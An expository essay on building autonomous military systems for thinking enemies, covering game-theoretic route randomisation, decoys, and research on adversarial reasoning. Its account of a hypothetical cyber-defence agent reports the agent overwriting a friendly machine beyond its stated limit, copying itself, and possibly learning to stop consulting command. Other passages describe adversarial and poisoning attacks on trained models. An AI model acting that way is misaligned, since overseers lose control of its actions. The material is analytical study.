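# Why autonomous military systems must be built for intelligent adversaries rather than random hazards

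## How a thinking enemy differs from random danger

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts for some period without a human operator's direction. Armed forces use or are developing systems such as aircraft that watch a stretch of front, driverless supply lorries, ground sensors that listen for movement, and software that searches for intruders on a network. Some are autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator.

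Autonomous military systems face both random hazards and intelligent adversaries. A random hazard, such as a storm, a rockfall or a worn bearing, is a danger whose probability does not depend on the system's design or on what the system does to avoid harm. A landslide does not become more likely on a road because a convoy relies on it. An intelligent adversary has goals, observes the system and chooses his actions to defeat it. Anything he does to make the system fail or lose its value is a countermeasure, and if he changes his methods after seeing what works, he is an adaptive adversary. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, made this contrast a requirement for battlefield machines, though he did not originate the distinction.

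Much of the careful work on this difference comes from risk analysis, which estimates how likely harms are and where to spend money against them. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) separated probabilistic uncertainty, caused by chance, from strategic uncertainty, caused by an interested opponent. The US Department of Homeland Security's first assessment of bioterrorism risk, finished in 2006, relied on event trees, which engineers use to study machinery failures. These diagrams branch at each thing that might happen and give every branch a probability. A National Academies committee that reviewed the assessment objected that the model also treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that took no account of how much damage each attack would do. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008)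 listed the failure to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries among the committee's main findings.

### Two rules for choosing

Take the case of pure chance first. Let *a* be an action open to the designer or the machine, *s* a state of the world (road clear, road blocked), P(s) the probability of that state and L(a, s) the loss that follows. The rule is:

choose *a* to minimise Σₛ P(s) · L(a, s)

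For each action, the designer weights each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the smallest total. The distribution P stays the same whichever action he picks, so he can estimate it once from records.

With an opponent there is no fixed P to estimate. Let *x* be the designer's strategy, *y* the opponent's, and L(x, y) the expected loss when the two meet. The rule becomes:

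choose *x* to minimise the maximum over *y* of L(x, y)

In worst-case, or minimax, design, the designer works out the most damaging reply to each of his possible strategies, then chooses the strategy whose most damaging reply does the least harm. Farooq and Zhu (2025), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, use the same formula to defend mobile networks. They describe its value as the most the defender can expect to lose, however the attacker behaves. But this guarantee covers only the attacks included in *y*, the list of replies the designer considered.

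A supply convoy shows how far apart the two rules can land. Suppose a driverless convoy has two roads to its destination. Landslides block road A on 10% of days and road B on 20%. If the convoy takes A with probability p, it fails on a share of days equal to

0.1p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 − 0.1p

which is smallest when p = 1. The convoy should always take A, and no mixing of the roads can improve on that.

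Now replace the landslides with an ambusher who can cover one road a day. If he guesses the road correctly he stops the convoy 90% of the time on A, where the ground suits him, and 60% of the time on B. If he guesses wrongly the convoy gets through. A convoy that always takes A will soon find him waiting there, and it loses 90% of its runs. Always taking B loses 60%. Suppose instead that the convoy draws its road at random each morning, taking A with probability p. Then:

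if he waits on A, the loss is 0.9p

if he waits on B, the loss is 0.6(1 − p)

He will choose whichever is larger. Raising p increases the loss on A and reduces the loss on B, so the larger of the two is as small as possible at the point where they are equal:

0.9p = 0.6 − 0.6p, hence 1.5p = 0.6 and p = 0.4

If the convoy takes road A on 40% of days and the other road on the remaining 60%, it loses 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of its runs when the ambusher waits on A, and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 when the ambusher waits on the other road. The convoy therefore loses 36% of its runs whichever road the ambusher picks.

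A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with set probabilities. The probabilities matter, because if a fair coin chose the road, the ambusher could wait on A every day and stop 45% of the runs. In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is how much an opponent who knows it can gain by playing the best reply. Always taking A lets the ambusher stop 90% of the runs, 54 percentage points more than the 36% he can be held to, while the 40–60 mix gives him nothing extra. But on days when only landslides threaten, the mix meets a blocked road 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16% of the time, compared with 10% for always taking A, so randomising is worthwhile only if an ambusher is there often enough.

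An opponent can watch a mixed strategy for months without defeating it, as long as he cannot see the random draw itself. Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2016), in *Optimal players policies for discrete and continuous ambush games*, point out that after many runs he can at best work out the probabilities, not which path the vehicle will take today. They also prove that if an ambush is equally harmful to the traveller wherever it happens, and the map contains κ routes that share no junction between start and finish, the probability of ambush is 1/κ when both sides play optimally. With three such routes, the chance is one in three. The convoy's 36% comes from the same logic, adjusted for unequal roads: 1 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.6) = 0.36. If all roads cross the same bridge, κ is 1 and randomness does not help.

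On real maps, the gap between the two rules can be larger than in the toy case. In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025) built a version of the game with the US Office of Naval Research. A planner picks a path through a road network, and an opponent with a limited budget picks road segments to attack. An attack on a bridge stops a vehicle 50% of the time, and an attack on ordinary road 20% of the time. In a simulated supply run in eastern Ukraine, from Kramatorsk to Niu-York, an opponent with the largest budget tested could attack three bridges and two stretches of ordinary road on the fastest route, so 8% of runs got through. Choosing a single fixed route with the enemy in mind raised that to about 20%, and the mixed strategy raised it to about 71%. The program found the mixed strategy in under three seconds by starting from a few routes and repeatedly adding each side's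 best reply to the other.

The same program helped much less on a long drive across southern California, where towns are sparse and the highways form bottlenecks. The mixed strategy got 29% through, compared with under 2% for the fastest route. All of these results come from simulations in which the planner knew the opponent's budget exactly.

### What an enemy does that chance does not

The convoy loses on road A because the ambusher responds to its choice, and this ability to respond is the basic difference between an enemy and a random hazard. An enemy responds to the design, looks for its weakest point, causes failures to happen together, sends false evidence and learns. A random hazard does none of these things, and each of them undermines a different part of ordinary engineering practice.

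An intelligent enemy can respond to a designer's forecasts as well as to the design, whereas forecasting a landslide has no effect on it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who learns of the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defenders will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they are probably too hard, and carries out the third. The ranking has therefore reduced the probability of the attacks that the experts called most likely to zero. If a different attacker, unsure of his own judgment, carries out whichever attack the experts rank first, any ranking comes true, even one from a random-number generator. An enemy can exploit a machine's habits in the same way. If a scout vehicle always drives around suspicious objects,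 the enemy can steer it by placing a few boxes by the roadside.

An enemy who searches for the weakest point changes where protection should go. Golany and colleagues found that under probabilistic risk the best policy concentrates resources on the sites where they do the most good, while under strategic risk it spreads them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. Suppose two depots hold ten lorries each, and there are three units of protection to allocate. Each unit saves one lorry at the northern depot or two at the southern. If a storm is equally likely to hit either depot, all three units should go to the south, because the storm then destroys either ten lorries or four, an average of seven. Putting two units in the north and one in the south leaves eight lorries exposed at each depot, which raises the average loss to eight. But an enemy chooses the depot where he can destroy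 more. If all the protection is in the south, he strikes the north and destroys ten lorries, whereas the spread limits him to eight at either depot. Golany and colleagues add that neither policy matches the common practice of allocating protection proportionally.

Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, which works best when components fail independently. If each of ten drones has a 10% chance of failing for reasons of its own, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times, or one in ten billion. Farooq and Zhu state the condition for this calculation when they estimate the risk that an attacker compromises a whole network: multiplying the separate risks is correct if attacks on different components are independent of one another. An enemy can break that assumption. Ten drones of one model share a radio, a navigation chip and the same trained object-recognition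 software, so an enemy who finds a flaw in any of these can defeat all ten at once. The chance of losing them all is then the chance that the enemy finds and uses such a flaw. If that chance is one in twenty, the true risk is 500 million times the calculated one. Shared failures can also happen by chance, through a cold night or a bad batch of batteries, and reliability engineers look for them. An enemy looks for them too, and can choose when to exploit them. Adding an eleventh drone of the same model improves the odds against independent faults but does not fix the shared flaw.

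An enemy can mislead a machine with false evidence. Suppose a sensor flags 90% of real missile launchers and 10% of harmless objects, and an area holds 100 launchers and 300 harmless objects. The sensor raises 90 correct flags and 30 false ones, so 75% of its flags are correct. Now suppose the enemy turns the harmless objects into decoys that resemble launchers closely enough for the sensor to flag 90% of them too. The sensor still raises 90 correct flags, but it also raises 270 false ones, so only 25% of its flags are correct.

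| | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless objects | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Decoys | 90 | 270 | 25% |

The sensor works as well as before, but the mix of objects in front of it has changed, and the enemy controls that mix. The sensor still finds as many launchers, and it would get the same score if its acceptance test were repeated with the original harmless objects.

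Decoys and spoofing both create false evidence. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. Jamming takes true evidence away by drowning a signal in interference. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) describes an infantry platoon that leaves a few ground sensors to guard a building it has cleared. Such sensors can typically only listen. Wind and stray dogs would be a nuisance, but Young and Kott judge that an intelligent adversary could easily spoof or defeat the sensors.

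Learning is the difference that makes the others grow with time, and it begins before the first attack. Brown and Cox work through a case with two possible attacks, A and B. Both sides believe at the outset that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with 0.6. An undefended success costs a million lives. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one of the two attacks, or to 200,000 for both. Since B looks better to the attacker, the ordinary analysis predicts B and puts the whole defence there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and uses it. With probability 0.4 he learns that it would not, and turns to A. The two defences then save, on average:

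defend B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives

defend both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives

Defending both is better, even though the defender's knowledge has not changed. If the attacker's research could shift the odds only slightly, defending B alone would still be right. The correct design therefore depends on what the enemy can discover, which the designer may not know.

Records of past attacks don't reliably show which method is the greater threat, because they depend on the enemy's choices. In another of Brown and Cox's invented cases, type A attacks have succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, so defending against A seems more urgent. But the attackers also know how each kind of team performed. Their elite teams succeeded in 50% of A attacks and 91% of B attacks, and their ordinary teams in 5% and 10%. B is easier for both, but A has the higher overall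 success rate because elite teams carried out nearly all of the A attacks and almost none of the B attacks. A defender who strengthens defences against A pushes the enemy towards B, which works better for him.

An enemy learns from what he can see of an autonomous system, so its designers have to consider what it reveals. They can use secrecy and deliberate misdirection against him, which would have no effect on a storm. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), a catalogue of ways to manage risk, lists both among its strategies for adaptive adversaries, which it says include military enemies.

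### Between chance and perfect play

The minimax rule assumes an opponent who always finds the most damaging reply. Few real enemies do, because they are short of time and information, make mistakes, and have aims besides damaging this particular machine. A designer who ignores these limits can suffer avoidable losses. If the ambusher picks his road by tossing a coin, the convoy's 40–60 mix still loses 36% of its runs, while always taking B would lose only 30%. But if the ambusher noticed that the convoy always took B, it would lose 60%.

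A quantal response model describes an opponent who chooses better options more often than worse ones but does not always choose the best. The usual formula makes the probability of an option proportional to e^(λu), where u is what the option is worth to him and λ measures how consistently he chooses the better options. At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows he approaches perfect play. Against a convoy that always takes A, an ambusher with λ = 0 stops 45% of runs, one with λ = 2 stops about 77%, and a perfect one stops 90%. *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets* (2019) uses quantal response for its attacker because the same researchers had earlier compared three models of imperfect attackers and found that this one led to the most cautious defence.

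Adversarial risk analysis instead models the attacker as a person with his own goals. In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), he has his own measure of success and sees the defences before deciding whether to attack. The defender does not know his aims or beliefs exactly, so she describes them with probabilities. In *Insider threat modeling* (2019), she works out which action would serve him best under each set of aims and beliefs he might have, and combines the results into a probability distribution over what he will do. She then minimises her expected loss under that distribution. This resembles the rule for random hazards, except that the probabilities come from the attacker's reasoning and, where he can see the defences, change when the defences change.

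That change also narrows an old dispute. Brown and Cox were answering a 2010 article in which Ezell and colleagues held that every probability, whether of an attack or an earthquake, is conditional on what the analyst knows. This is hard to fault as a statement about probability. But when an expert's single number for "probability of attack" replaces any account of how the attacker decides, the number does not change when the defences do. Brown and Cox accept that an analyst can model what the attacker may learn. Where the analyst cannot, they recommend choosing the defence that minimises the maximum expected loss over all the probabilities that remain possible.

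A limited defence can do more good against a calculating enemy than against random danger. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) tested this with data on expected property losses in ten American cities, a few of which account for most of the value. The defence scored 53% on average against an attacker who always struck the most valuable undefended city, but less than 9% against one who struck at random. The purposeful attacker does more damage when there is no defence, but he is predictable, so the defender knows which cities to protect. This advantage depends on having many targets of very unequal value.

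Planners therefore have to estimate how strong an opponent will be, and the route-planning experiments give some idea of how much a bad estimate matters. On the Ukrainian map, Černý and colleagues tested plans made for an opponent with a budget of one against an opponent with a budget of six. Only 42% of runs got through, compared with 71% under a plan made for the right opponent. Overestimating the opponent did no harm on this map, and 90% of runs got through when a plan made for a budget of six was used against a budget of one. On the sparse Californian map, overestimating the opponent did more harm than underestimating him. It lowered the share of runs that got through from 75% to 64%, while underestimating him lowered it only from 29% to 26%, because with so few roads even the right plan could do little against a strong opponent.

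## The case for machines that reason about the enemy

A designer who cannot know in advance how strong the enemy will be, or what he will try, can build a machine that works out during the mission what the enemy is attempting and how he might be misleading it. A small group of military researchers, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, hold that autonomous systems need this ability to survive. Their argument relies on a distinction between intelligent adversaries and random hazards that is older than these systems. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, drew it after a wartime attempt to predict where a bomber would fly.

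### Wiener's predictor and his two devils

*The Ontology of the Enemy*, by the historian Peter Galison (1994), starts with a letter of 20 September 1940 in which Norbert Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research. German aircraft were bombing Britain, and Wiener later designed a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell took up to 20 seconds to reach its target. An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second covers two kilometres in that time, so a gunner who aimed at its present position would miss. If the pilot swerved, a gunner who assumed a straight path would also miss.

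Wiener treated the aircraft's path as a statistical process. The interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) describes how his device worked. Radar followed the aircraft, and the machine used statistics on its movements over the last several tens of seconds to estimate where it would be when the shell arrived. It started afresh with each aircraft because data from one pilot did not predict another's movements well. A rocking motion might come from the pilot's habits, a fault in the aircraft or a gust of wind, but the machine dealt only with the combined result.

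If x(t) is the aircraft's position at time t, T is the shell's time of flight and x̂ is the predicted position, the simplest form of the rule is:

choose x̂ to minimise the average of [x(t + T) − x̂(t + T)]²

Wiener (1948) gives this in *Cybernetics* as the simplest test of a good prediction, though not the only one. The rule has the same weakness as the one for landslides, because it assumes that whatever produced the past data will keep behaving the same way.

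The predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, too short to be of practical use, though the officials who saw it found even that uncanny. No pilot had the chance to study it and fly against it, but suppose one had. If he swerves left 70% of the time, a gun that always aims to the more likely side will aim correctly 70% of the time. Once he knows that the gun's aim depends on his past swerves, he can swerve right 70% of the time instead. The gun will then aim correctly only 30% of the time until its statistics reflect the change, at which point he can switch back.

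Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, described this difference in terms of two devils. The scientist's opponent is the "Augustinian" devil, who stands for the disorder in nature and our own ignorance. He may be very hard to understand, but he does not change his behaviour to confuse us again once we have found him out. Nature, Wiener wrote, does not invent new ways of jamming our communication with the world. The "Manichaean" devil wants to win by any trick, so he keeps his policy secret and changes it if we show signs of discovering it.

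Wiener argued that a research physicist can succeed despite many bad days, because nature will not exploit his mistakes. A chess player's worst moments matter more than his best, since an alert opponent can win from a single error. Wiener admitted that he might be prejudiced, because carelessness had always spoiled his own chess. But he thought that the scientist's habit of treating his opponent as honourable made him easy to dupe in war and politics.

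A machine can be built to face an opponent of this kind. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener described early programs for competitive games such as draughts. The machine scored each possible move by features such as the number and mobility of the pieces, then adjusted the weight of each feature based on the results of won and lost games. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

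### Why survival might depend on it

Kott applied much the same contrast to what he calls the Internet of Battle Things, in which large numbers of networked sensors, vehicles, munitions and programs work alongside soldiers. He writes that their world is "intentionally hostile and not merely randomly dangerous". In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, Kott and Stump (2019) therefore argue that machines that do not constantly think about an opponent who plans to deceive and defeat them "will not survive long enough to be useful".

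Kott expects the enemy to destroy machines with gunfire or directed-energy weapons, jam the links between machines and between machines and people, and feed the machines misleading information. He also expects the enemy to plant malware on them, which he considers perhaps the most dangerous form of attack.

Jamming has the widest consequences for design. Because the enemy will interfere with communications, Kott argues, a small robot can't rely on sending its data to a large computer elsewhere. It has to do its computing on board, with light processors and little power, whereas most successful AI in 2018 relied on large computers and plentiful electricity. The robot can't count on an operator's advice either, and a team of robots has to keep cooperating when messages arrive late or not at all.

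When an enemy changes tactics, a robot also has few examples of the new tactic to learn from. Kott and Stump contrast this with ImageNet, the large collection of labelled pictures that helped to start modern deep learning. Each ImageNet picture shows one main object, whereas a robot's camera shows unlabelled objects half-hidden among rubble, and the enemy may have staged some of the scene. Standard training also lets each example change the model only slightly, so a robot that has met a new trick twice will have learned almost nothing from it. Kott and Stump propose faster learning methods, including domain adaptation, which adjusts an existing model to new surroundings, and meta-learning, which trains a system in how to learn.

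But a machine that learns quickly from a few examples also learns quickly from a few planted ones. Take a simple learner that moves its estimate a fraction *w* of the way towards each new observation. If the enemy plants *k* identical false observations, the estimate moves this share of the way to the value he wants:

1 − (1 − w)ᵏ

If *w* is the weight given to each new observation, three identical false observations move the estimate 3% of the way to the false value when *w* is 0.01, and 66% when it is 0.3. When errors are random, a designer can use records of the sensor's noise to choose a *w* that balances speed and steadiness. But an enemy who learns that *w* can work out how many false observations he needs.

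Kott and Stump note that deliberately altered inputs can fool a trained model, and that such attacks are very hard to detect in isolation. They recommend checking the model against other models and other kinds of data. For example, a camera might show a lorry where a heat sensor detects no warm engine. Cross-checking makes deception harder, since the enemy must falsify several kinds of evidence consistently, but it adds sensors and computing to a machine that has little power to spare.

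The enemy will also hunt for the machine itself, so the machine needs to hide and defend itself. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018) describes ground warfare in about 2035 to 2050, where small information collectors fly, perch and crawl while reasoning about who might detect them. The claim that machines need such reasoning to survive is therefore a forecast based on the nature of the battlefield. Kott does not compare losses among machines with and without adversarial reasoning, which is the evidence that would settle the claim.

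In both his paper on battle things and his cyber-defence article, he argues that machines must reason about the enemy to survive and be useful. An unarmed driverless lorry that recognises the signs of an ambush would meet that requirement. He does not conclude that machines should choose whom to attack. In the battle things paper he expects people to control munitions, assuming that the combatants will respect a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, though he adds that nobody can predict what other countries will decide. In the cyber-defence article he allows munitions more independence. They may recognise moving targets, evade countermeasures and divide "authorized targets" among themselves, though American ones would have to comply with the Pentagon's restrictions.

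### What robotics left out

Young and Kott complained that robotics research had paid too little attention to operating in the presence of an intelligent enemy. This gap matters if a military robot's survival depends on reasoning about the enemy. Many researchers had studied how several robots can patrol an area together, but most had not considered an intruder who watches the patrol and looks for a way around it. The few studies that did include such an intruder found the problem significantly harder.

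Young and Kott propose a squad of three to five small robots, with five to ten fixed sensors, to guard the cleared building that a few ground sensors could not protect. One way to control the robots is through simple reactions, without a central plan. For example, a robot might follow "virtual pheromones", digital markers that steer it towards the places the squad has gone longest without visiting. This method needs little computing and still works when communications fail, but Young and Kott warn that an intelligent adversary could exploit the robots' behaviour.

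A small calculation shows how. Suppose one robot guards four rooms and checks a room every five minutes, always choosing the one it has left longest. It will visit the rooms in a fixed cycle and return to each after 20 minutes. An intruder who needs ten minutes in a room can enter just after the robot leaves, and the robot will never catch him. If the robot instead draws each room at random, with equal chances, it still visits each room every 20 minutes on average. But in the intruder's ten minutes it makes two more checks, and the chance that at least one of them is in his room is:

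1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, or about 44%

The fixed cycle would be better against a gas leak that could start in any room at any time, because no leak would go unnoticed for more than 20 minutes.

Random patrols don't require the robot to know anything about the intruder. Young and Kott also want it to estimate his likely routes into and through the building, so that it can patrol those more often. They suggest that algorithms from RAID, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, could do this on a small robot's processor.

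The survey appeared in 2016 but cites web pages consulted in March 2009, so its complaint applies best to research from around 2009. The 2025 route-planning work by Černý and colleagues makes an intelligent opponent central to the problem.

### Recognising intent, finding deception, planning for the reply

Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, define adversarial reasoning as inferring and anticipating an enemy's perceptions, intentions and actions. They wrote while RAID, which began in 2004, was still running. They list military robots among the uses of adversarial reasoning because, they argue, a highly autonomous aircraft must reason about what its adversaries are likely to do to survive.

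Reasoning about an enemy begins with recognising his intent and plan from the information available. Suppose a ground robot sees two vehicles stop on either side of a bridge. It has to judge whether their crews are resting, guarding the bridge or preparing an ambush, and it cannot tell from the vehicles' positions alone. Kott and Ownby would have the machine consider the terrain and weather, the enemy's doctrine, training, supplies and biases, and his beliefs about the friendly force. An ambush is less likely, for example, if the enemy does not know that the robot is coming.

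A capable enemy will try to hide his plan and plant false signs of another one, so the machine also has to check for deception. It then forms a strategy that allows for the enemy's likely responses. The robot at the bridge has to predict what the crews will do if it turns back, and assess whether they parked there to send it down another road.

Kott and Ownby argue that game theory alone is not enough for reasoning about an enemy. It can find a good strategy once someone has written down the players' options and aims, but a commander has many options, and some of his aims are hidden. They want to combine game theory with automated planning, control theory, machine learning and cognitive modelling, which represents how a person perceives and decides. They concede that the field still had far to go. CADET, the battle-planning program they use as an example of the state of the art, did not reason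 explicitly about deception.

Even a simple case shows what reasoning about deception can achieve. Wiener took from John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, the point that a poker player does not bluff only to win the hand. He also bluffs so that his opponents can't be certain that a high bet means a good hand. Suppose a surveillance drone has to cross a valley where the enemy keeps a missile launcher on one day in five. The launcher's radar is always on when it is there, and on a share *b* of the other days the enemy switches on a dummy radar. A completed flight is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0. Flying on when the launcher is there costs 3, because the enemy destroys the drone. The average daily value of two simple policies is:

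turn back whenever a radar is on: 0.8(1 − b)

ignore the radar and always fly on: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2

If the enemy never bluffs, believing the radar is worth 0.8 a day. If he bluffs every day, it is worth nothing, because the drone never crosses the valley. Believing the radar and ignoring it are equally good when *b* is 0.75. Given the value of *b*, the drone can believe the radar when *b* is below 0.75 and ignore it when *b* is above, so its average never falls below 0.2. This limits what the enemy can gain by bluffing, even though the drone still cannot tell a dummy radar from a real one on any given day.

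If the launcher is known to be there on one day in five, the drone can work out *b* by counting signals. If the radar is on 60% of the time, *b* is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. But the enemy also decides how often to bring the launcher in. If that frequency is unknown, the same 60% could come from an enemy who brings the launcher in on 60% of days and never bluffs. A drone that turns back at every signal cannot tell these two cases apart. It needs another source of evidence, or it has to risk flying on despite a signal.

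### A software agent that defends a machine from inside

Kott's most developed proposal is a program that runs on a military machine and fights malware. He considers this cyber-defence agent exceptionally important because malware can attack every other intelligent machine on the battlefield, and none of them can survive without the agent's protection.

People do most of this work when a network is in one place and they can reach it. Sensors send their records to a central office, where specialists look for intruders and remove them. Kott expects this arrangement to fail on a future battlefield because there will be too many machines, attacks will move too fast, and jamming or radio silence will cut the machines off from the office. The few soldiers nearby will have other duties and probably lack the right skills. He therefore designs his agent on the assumption that the enemy has, or may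 have, already broken into at least one onboard computer.

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* takes an imaginary agent, Blue-17, through such an attack. Blue-17 guards one device, on which the enemy has planted a hostile agent called Red-35. Events run as follows:

1. Blue-17 watches the device's network traffic and searches its logs for signs of intrusion, such as failed logins and unusual crashes. It finds activity that points to Red-35.
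2. It sends an encrypted request for instructions to the command post, disguised as ordinary traffic. The enemy is disrupting communications, and no answer comes.
3. It asks two neighbouring agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23, for advice. Both receive the request, but no reply reaches Blue-17 in time.
4. Blue-17 acts alone. Because it is not certain that it has identified Red-35 correctly, it first moves the suspect into a honeypot, a sealed-off imitation of a real system, where it can observe what the suspect does.
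5. A late reply arrives from Blue-23, but the digital signature that should prove its origin is invalid. Blue-17 rejects the message and concludes that the enemy may have taken over Blue-23.
6. It isolates Blue-23 and replaces it with a clean copy of itself.

The agent has to sit outside the operating system it protects, because malware that controls the system can feed false information to any program inside it. The agent must also run on a small processor and raise very few false alarms, since each one may cut off communications that a unit needs. If one connection in 10,000 is hostile, an agent that blocks every hostile connection and 0.1% of harmless ones will block about ten harmless connections for each hostile one.

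An intelligent enemy might also set a trap in this scenario. An invalid signature shows that something is wrong with the message, but not that the enemy controls Blue-23. The enemy could have sent a badly signed message in Blue-23's name so that Blue-17 would disable a healthy ally and overwrite its software. To guard against this, Blue-17 would have to work out who gains if it acts on the message, which it cannot do by checking signatures alone.

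An agent that can delete software and copy itself is dangerous to its own side. Kott accepts that it may break a friendly computer or destroy important data, but argues that commanders must weigh this against the deaths and destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. He would confine its destructive actions to the computer it runs on. Blue-17 exceeds that limit when it overwrites Blue-23. To keep copies from spreading, *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* proposes that several machines approve each transfer, and that a copy delete itself if it leaves its own network. It also warns that an agent may learn the wrong lessons. After enough unanswered requests, Blue-17 might conclude that asking the command post for instructions is pointless.

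Kott wrote in 2018 that no such agent existed, though researchers had built some of the parts. His cyber-defence article describes a Purdue University experiment in which Fei and colleagues installed an autonomous agent on a four-rotor drone and attacked the drone through its software and hardware. The agent detected various attacks and took over the controls to recover from them. Commercial security products were developing in the same direction, but Kott expected them to keep relying on a central server, which would leave the program on each machine with less autonomy.

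The proposal also had support outside the United States. In 2016 NATO's Science and Technology Organization set up a research group on autonomous agents for cyber defence, which held a workshop in Prague the following year. The group turned the idea into a plan with stages that others could check, although Kott chaired it, so its work is not independent confirmation of his argument. At the end of the first stage, testers would compare the agent's plans for repairing a compromised system with those of experienced human defenders. In the second, the enemy's malware would change its methods, and the agent would have to restore the system to acceptable performance within a few attempts. In the last, a team of agents would have to handle an intrusion that none of them could handle alone.

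## The case for putting reliability and quick replacement first

Kott's argument about what an enemy will try doesn't show that a machine's own reasoning is the best use of a limited budget. Ordinary faults and cheap countermeasures may cause most of the harm. If so, reliable parts, working radios and a second sensor will save more machines than software that models the enemy's intentions. If the enemy soon finds a countermeasure to every design anyway, an army may do better with cheap machines that it can alter or replace within weeks.

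### What it takes to fool a military model

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an enemy could use adversarial examples to hide a valuable target from the US military. An adversarial example, a much-studied threat, is an input altered on purpose so that a trained model misjudges it. In the scenario, US forces search with aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio traffic. Trained models sift the results because people have time to examine only a few.

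Secrecy did little to protect an image-recognition model in one experiment. The small model sorted pictures of cars, ships, dogs and other objects with 73% accuracy. An attacker with an exact copy of the model could reduce its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the right design could still reduce it to 18% by working out the changes on a substitute model. However, both attackers could alter every pixel of a picture, which someone standing beside a lorry cannot do to the images from a drone overhead.

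For a physical test, the researchers drove a Jeep through high desert with printed patterns attached and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three models that would search the film. When they inserted the patterns digitally, detection fell to almost nothing. The printed versions confused the models only at low altitude, because above about 100 feet the camera could not resolve them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, at the distances from which military aircraft watch, a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field, so it could not hide a moving vehicle.

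They add that a pattern that worked on 99% of video frames would still fail often enough to give the vehicle away. At 30 frames a second, the model would detect the vehicle once every 1 ÷ (30 × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds. They acknowledge that this assumes errors in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames of one vehicle from one angle are nearly identical, so a pattern that works on one will probably work on the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

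In simulated radar images, placing small metal reflectors on vehicles cut a model's score for finding and identifying them from 57% to 32%. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. Real reflectors would also show up as bright spots and draw attention to the vehicles.

The voice test compared a sophisticated attack with crude ones. A model had to identify speakers of Mandarin from recordings, which the researchers altered in four ways.

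| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Attack calculated from a speech model | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Two of the three crude changes did more harm than the calculated attack, and a listener would not notice a 10% cut in the sampling rate. The comparison is a little unfair, since the calculated attack was meant to corrupt transcripts, not to disguise speakers. It succeeded against transcription every time in digital form. But it required complete knowledge of the model and stopped working when the researchers sent the recording over a radio.

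Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They did not consider decoys or attackers who break into a network and change the data directly. An intruder with that access can do more harm than altering images. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on its model if the attacker has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. On this evidence, ordinary network security and a second kind of sensor should take priority over building a model that can resist every altered image.

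### The price of expecting an enemy

Protection against an enemy also costs something on days when he is absent. In the convoy example, always taking road A loses 10% of runs to landslides when there is no enemy, and 90% when an ambusher is waiting. The 40–60 mix loses 16% and 36%. Let *q* be the chance that an enemy is present on a given day and, for simplicity, count only the ambush on those days. The expected losses are:

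always A: 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q = 0.1 + 0.8q

the mix: 0.16(1 − q) + 0.36q = 0.16 + 0.2q

The mix is better when:

0.16 + 0.2q < 0.1 + 0.8q, hence 0.06 < 0.6q and q > 0.1

Randomising therefore loses fewer runs on average once the chance of an enemy exceeds 10%. At exactly 10%, both policies lose 18% of runs. Compromises such as taking A on 70% of days never beat the better of the two. More generally, if a protective measure increases losses by *c* on a quiet day and reduces them by *g* on a day with an enemy, it reduces average losses when *q* is greater than *c* ÷ (*c* + *g*). For the convoy, that threshold is 6 ÷ (6 + 54), or 10%.

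An ambush may destroy a lorry, whereas a landslide that blocks the road usually just delays it, but this calculation treats the two as equally bad. If an ambushed run is five times as bad as a blocked one, *g* rises from 54 to 270 and the threshold falls to about 2%.

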